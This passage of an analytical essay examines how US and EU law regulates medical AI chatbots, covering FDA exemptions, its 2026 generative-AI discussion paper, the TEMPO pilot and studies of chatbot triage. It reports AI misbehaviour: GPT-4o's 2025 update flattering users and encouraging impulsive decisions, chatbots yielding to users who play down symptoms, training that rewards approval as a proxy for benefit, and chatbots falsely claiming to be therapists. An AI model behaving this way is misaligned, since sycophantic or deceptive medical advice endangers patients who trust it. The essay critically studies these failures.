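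The distinction between urgent and distant predictions is sensible if the danger is that a doctor has no time to question the software, but it doesn't work well if the danger is that the software has the wrong objective. A doctor who gets a false warning about the next 24 hours will usually find out within a day. A ten-year risk score, which is now easier to sell without review, could mislead the same doctor for years if it was trained on the wrong label, because the patients whose risk it underestimates won't fall ill until much later.

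### Advice that crosses the line

The exemption assumes that a maker can control what kind of advice its software gives. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with GPT-4 and Llama-3. They instructed the models to keep their answers within the FDA's criteria for exempt software, then gave them clinical situations. The models complied on preventive care. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific, urgent advice that the FDA treats as a device function.

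The result shows that a written instruction can't guarantee a product's legal status. It is less clear that the models behaved badly, because staying within the exemption is only a proxy for giving good advice. Someone whose friend has collapsed needs a specific answer quickly, and a chatbot trained never to give one would protect its maker legally but put the friend at greater risk.

Good advice also doesn't help if people can't get it out of the chatbot or don't follow it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9%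 of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the problem.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's dedicated health product on cases written by clinicians. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergency cases. It was also more likely to change its recommendation when the case mentioned a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. Because the study used written cases, it could not measure how many real patients stayed at home because of such advice.

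Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies, but researchers are slow to test them. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 publications on medical language models from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The average time between a model's release and a study of it rose from about four months to eighteen, and the median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify its version, so nobody could repeat them exactly.

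Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials are out of date because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take a long time. Among studies of model families that were still receiving updates, randomised trials were no further behind than other research, but 62% of the randomised trials tested a discontinued family. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer could easily have discontinued a model that was current when a trial began in 2023 by the time the trial was published in 2025. The delay would then look like a poor choice of model. The comparison of up-to-date families also includes only 22 randomised trials.

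One good suggestion is that a trial treat the model as a replaceable part and move to a newer version during the study. But the result would then apply to a service that uses a series of models, and a regulator would have to decide whether it provides enough evidence about the next model in the series.

### One model in three products

Suppose a company trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It then adjusts the model so that its answers score well with human raters, or with a second model trained to imitate them. The company sells the same model in three forms.

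| Product | Declared purpose | Legal status in the United States | What the FDA examines before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | General help, "not for diagnosis or treatment" | Not a device | Nothing |
| Assistant that shows doctors treatment options and the guidelines behind them | Supporting a professional who can check the basis | Exempt if it meets the criteria | Nothing |
| App that tells patients their next insulin dose | Managing type 2 diabetes | Device | The finished app |

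A man with diabetes could ask a public chatbot how much insulin to take and get the same dose that an app built on the same model would give him, although only the app has been reviewed. A company could instead have a fixed rule set the dose, as UpDoc seems to have done, and the FDA would then review a product in which the model never chooses a dose. In 2024, UpDoc's technology reportedly used several models, including GPT-4, which was also available in ChatGPT, but the FDA's record doesn't identify what the cleared version uses.

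All three products have the same training objective, which rewards answers that raters approve of as a proxy for answers that leave the user better off. Approval is a poor guide to benefit when people prefer to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

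A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is dangerous in medicine, because a patient may want to hear that chest pain is only indigestion. OpenAI caught this fault in one of its models within days because it was obvious in ordinary conversation. A milder version, in which the model became slightly too reassuring about symptoms, could have lasted much longer.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

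On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking for opinions on devices that contain generative AI. The agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper proposes no change of policy and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper also leaves open which chatbots are devices. The FDA's paper therefore concerns only products whose makers failed to avoid review or chose to undergo it.

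The FDA would judge risk by what the software does and how serious an error could be. Software that only provides information ranks lowest on the first scale, followed by software that directs someone to act, software that acts under a professional's supervision, and software that acts alone. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot can move up this scale during one conversation. It may begin with general facts about headaches and end by telling the user to skip the hospital.

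A product's risk rating determines how hard anyone will look for a wrong objective, but it doesn't reveal one. One of the FDA's questions comes close to doing so. For software that tells patients how urgently they need care, the agency asks about the harm from sending too many people to hospital as well as too few. A maker who answers has to say how the two errors compare, much as the designers of ACAS X had to decide how heavily to penalise a needless alert. A reviewer could then check whether the training reflects that comparison.

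### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

The FDA's main idea for premarket review is a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the product on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks covering areas such as medical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour. It would then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, such as with past patients' data, with actors playing patients, or in "shadow deployment", where the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it. For some products the FDA might want a prospective clinical study.

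Benchmarks are the weakest of these checks for finding a wrong objective. Suppose a chatbot tells 95% of people with worrying chest pain to seek emergency care. Some of them object that it is probably nothing, and the chatbot gives in to each objection with a probability of 10%. After five objections, the share of people who still have the right advice is:

0.95 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.56

This chatbot would score 95% on a benchmark with one question per case, because its medical knowledge is fine and the fault comes from its training to please. A longer test in which an actor keeps objecting would expose the fault, but only if the test's designer had thought to include the objections. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients did not make the mistakes that real people made, which is a further reason for caution.

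Shadow deployment shows what the software would have advised in real cases, but nobody sees the advice, so the test can't show how people would respond to it. The old mammography software would have looked good in such a test because it did mark cancers.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and that a maker needs to know what counts as passing before starting either. Those criteria should come from the product's specification, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for software whose outputs vary and keep changing. Lenz suggests that this question should come first, and she is right. If the pass mark is agreement with what doctors usually say, for example, a chatbot can pass by copying their mistakes, just as Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict doctors'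 suspicions.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also objects to the idea of competency. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to test specific tasks under defined conditions, such as recognising when a patient needs more urgent care, instead of implying that software has a general, human-like competence. This would make objectives easier to set, because a good result is much easier to define for a single task than for being a good doctor. A doctor who passes a cardiology exam has probably also learned to say "I don't know", but there is no reason to assume the same of a model that passes.

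### Files on the underlying model

Most companies that make medical chatbots will build them on someone else's model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it confidential "master files", which device makers could refer to in their own applications. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a gelatine capsule maker telling the FDA, but not its customers, what is in the capsules.

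This is the only FDA suggestion that could reveal a training objective directly. A developer could state in its file what the raters were asked to reward, or that users' approval had been added to the training signal. A reviewer who knew this could ask the device maker to test longer conversations with reluctant patients. But filing would be voluntary, and developers with the most awkward training methods would have the least reason to take part. The example Covington mentions is a model card, which is usually a short summary of what a model can do and how it performed in tests. The FDA would also still approve or reject only the finished device, not the model itself.

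Unlike the gelatine in an approved capsule, which stays the same, a general-purpose model may be replaced by its developer every few months. A device maker that uses the model may not find out until its product behaves differently. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes.

### Less evidence before sale, more after

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat their benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians read samples of conversations, and watch for falling performance. Repeating a benchmark can reveal changes in a model but not faults that the benchmark missed the first time. Clinicians have a better chance of finding those faults, since they might notice in real conversations that the chatbot keeps giving in to users, but they still wouldn't see what happened to the patient.

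Lenz says that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Evidence from existing devices also suggests that little is learned about them after sale. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Monitoring can replace premarket evidence only if someone collects the data and the FDA can act on the results.

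New rules will take time. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and important guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions.

### TEMPO: sale first, evidence later

An FDA pilot programme called TEMPO already lets companies offer a few digital health devices without premarket authorisation if the devices are for patients in a Medicare programme for chronic diseases. In return, the companies must collect data on how well the devices work and share it with the FDA, which expects them to apply for authorisation afterwards. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses.

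The FDA chose Dexcom as the first participant in its digital device pilot in July 2026, and the pilot has since grown to four participants, according to MedTech Dive. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that two of them use generative AI. Cadence Solutions' software helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, and Limbic's provides cognitive behavioural therapy through a voice agent. American patients may therefore receive therapy from a generative device before the FDA has authorised one.

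TEMPO has an advantage over accuracy testing because it measures whether patients improve. If Limbic's agent had learned to keep patients comfortable instead of helping them recover, their depression scores might show it even if transcripts of their pleasant conversations did not. The data could still mislead, because people usually start treatment for high blood pressure or depression when they are at their worst, and many would improve somewhat without it. If the companies don't have a comparison group, that improvement will look like an effect of the software. Randomly giving some patients access a few months before others would deal with this problem without denying anyone the device for long.

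### What doctors, companies and patients asked for

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telehealth lobby also asked for manufacturers to be accountable, and for advance agreement on which later changes need no new review (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

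The providers have a strong case on objectives, because a hospital can't see what a model's training rewarded. But a developer can't easily see what happens to patients after a conversation ends, and making it solely responsible wouldn't give it that evidence. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, takes a middle position in MedTech Dive. She thinks that vendors should make sure their products keep working, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

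The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to assume that software is riskier because patients use it directly. It argued that an app that prepares questions for an appointment is safer than one that recommends changing medication today. That is true of those two apps, but patients are less able than doctors to recognise bad advice, which is why the FDA is concerned.

Patient groups are worried about what the paper leaves out. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, including those not marketed for health. Mental health is the clearest example. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for their mental health. He also said that some commercial chatbots falsely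 claim to be therapists. The FDA has never authorised an AI device for mental health, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors.

### A brake that also diverts

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies concentrate on administrative work and following established guidelines, and many intend to continue doing so until the FDA explains what it wants. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Erez Kaminski, who runs a company that helps device makers with compliance, said that some firms wait while others go ahead, depending on their size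 and appetite for risk.

This testimony comes from people who sell regulatory advice, and they do not say how many products companies delayed or redesigned. But it fits better evidence, including Stern's findings on pioneering devices and the slow growth of AI diagnosis in the AMA's surveys. The FDA's count of authorised generative devices was still zero almost four years after ChatGPT's release, although the technology was plainly good enough for companies to want to sell it.

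Device law probably slows generative AI in the uses it covers. The effect on patients depends on where companies direct their effort instead. UpDoc is an encouraging case. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, advises those that want to avoid the longer De Novo route to keep language models away from final clinical decisions and to put a fixed, testable rule behind the conversation. A company that follows this advice to save time also gets a product whose objective somebody can check. If companies move from diagnosis into scheduling and billing, their mistakes also do less harm.

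Patients still have medical questions when no authorised product is sold to answer them, so they ask a general chatbot, which has had no outside check for that use. A cautious company that wants to build a symptom checker must prove that it works, but its largest competitor, the general chatbot, is exempt as long as it isn't described as a symptom checker. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that sharp lines between risk categories would lead manufacturers to design around the lines instead of the risk. The sharpest such line already exists in law, between products with a declared medical purpose and those without one.

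### Europe's "intended purpose"

Much as in the United States, software is a device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, as shown by its label, instructions and advertising. A general chatbot that claims no such purpose is outside the regulation. The EU is stricter about software that does claim a medical purpose, because it has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to check products. The second product in the table, the assistant for doctors, would therefore usually need an outside assessment in the EU but not in the United States.

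The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need third-party assessment. Like device law, the Act relies on a system's intended purpose, but it covers some changes of use that device law can miss. If a hospital or company gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, the Act treats that organisation as the system's provider, with the provider's duties. This rule applies when an organisation deliberately turns a chatbot into a triage tool, but it does little about patients who ask the chatbot what to do.

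An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Notified bodies continue to assess these devices, so the delay matters less in medicine than in fields where the AI Act would be the first check.

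Another part of the Act applies regardless of intended purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation covering the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. American device reviewers never get as far as asking a very similar question. However, developers don't need anyone to approve what they report, and some open models are exempt. An official who read that a model was optimised for users' approval would also have no medical standard to compare it with.

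### Approving the model itself

If the purpose test leaves general chatbots unregulated, one alternative is to review each model before anyone can use it for any purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a similar system to the US Senate in May 2023, in which an agency would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well the FDA's method would transfer to AI. This method, known in the paper as approval regulation, requires a company to run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government bases its licensing decision partly or wholly on the results.

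They are not opposed to an approval system but think that simply copying an existing one would fit badly, for four main reasons. It is hard to define the product. With advanced models, experts may not know which harms are possible, let alone how likely they are. A model may also harm people who don't use it. Responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that adapt the model and those that run it. They expect regulators to learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods before an approval system could work well.

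The most serious difficulty for medical chatbots is defining the product. A drug trial tests the same pill that pharmacies will sell if it is approved. A language model's behaviour depends on the instructions around it, the documents it can search and any later training, so approval of the bare model would be weak evidence about a symptom checker built on it. A trial also needs an endpoint, which for a blood pressure drug might be strokes, but a model that also writes code and marks essays has no single outcome that an agency could measure. An agency could require a medical test for every general model because people will certainly ask medical questions, but it would then have to require tests for law, finance and everything else that millions of people ask about.

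The other obstacle is that developers replace models within months, while the MASAI trial took almost five years to produce its final results. Even De Novo review, which took about 11 months for the first sepsis device, would take longer than many models stay in use. A regulator that required patient outcome data for each version would keep every current model off the market, but if it accepted benchmarks instead, it would miss the most important faults.

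A narrower rule could avoid some of these problems by relying on evidence of how people use a product instead of its declared purpose. It could require any company whose chatbot answers health questions from more than, say, ten million people a week to disclose what its training rewards, test the product with real users and let outside researchers follow what happens to some of them. The company could keep selling the chatbot during the tests, so the rule would not delay access as premarket review does. It would leave people exposed to a bad objective until someone found it, but the 230 million people who already consult one such product every week are exposed now, and nobody has a duty to check its objective.
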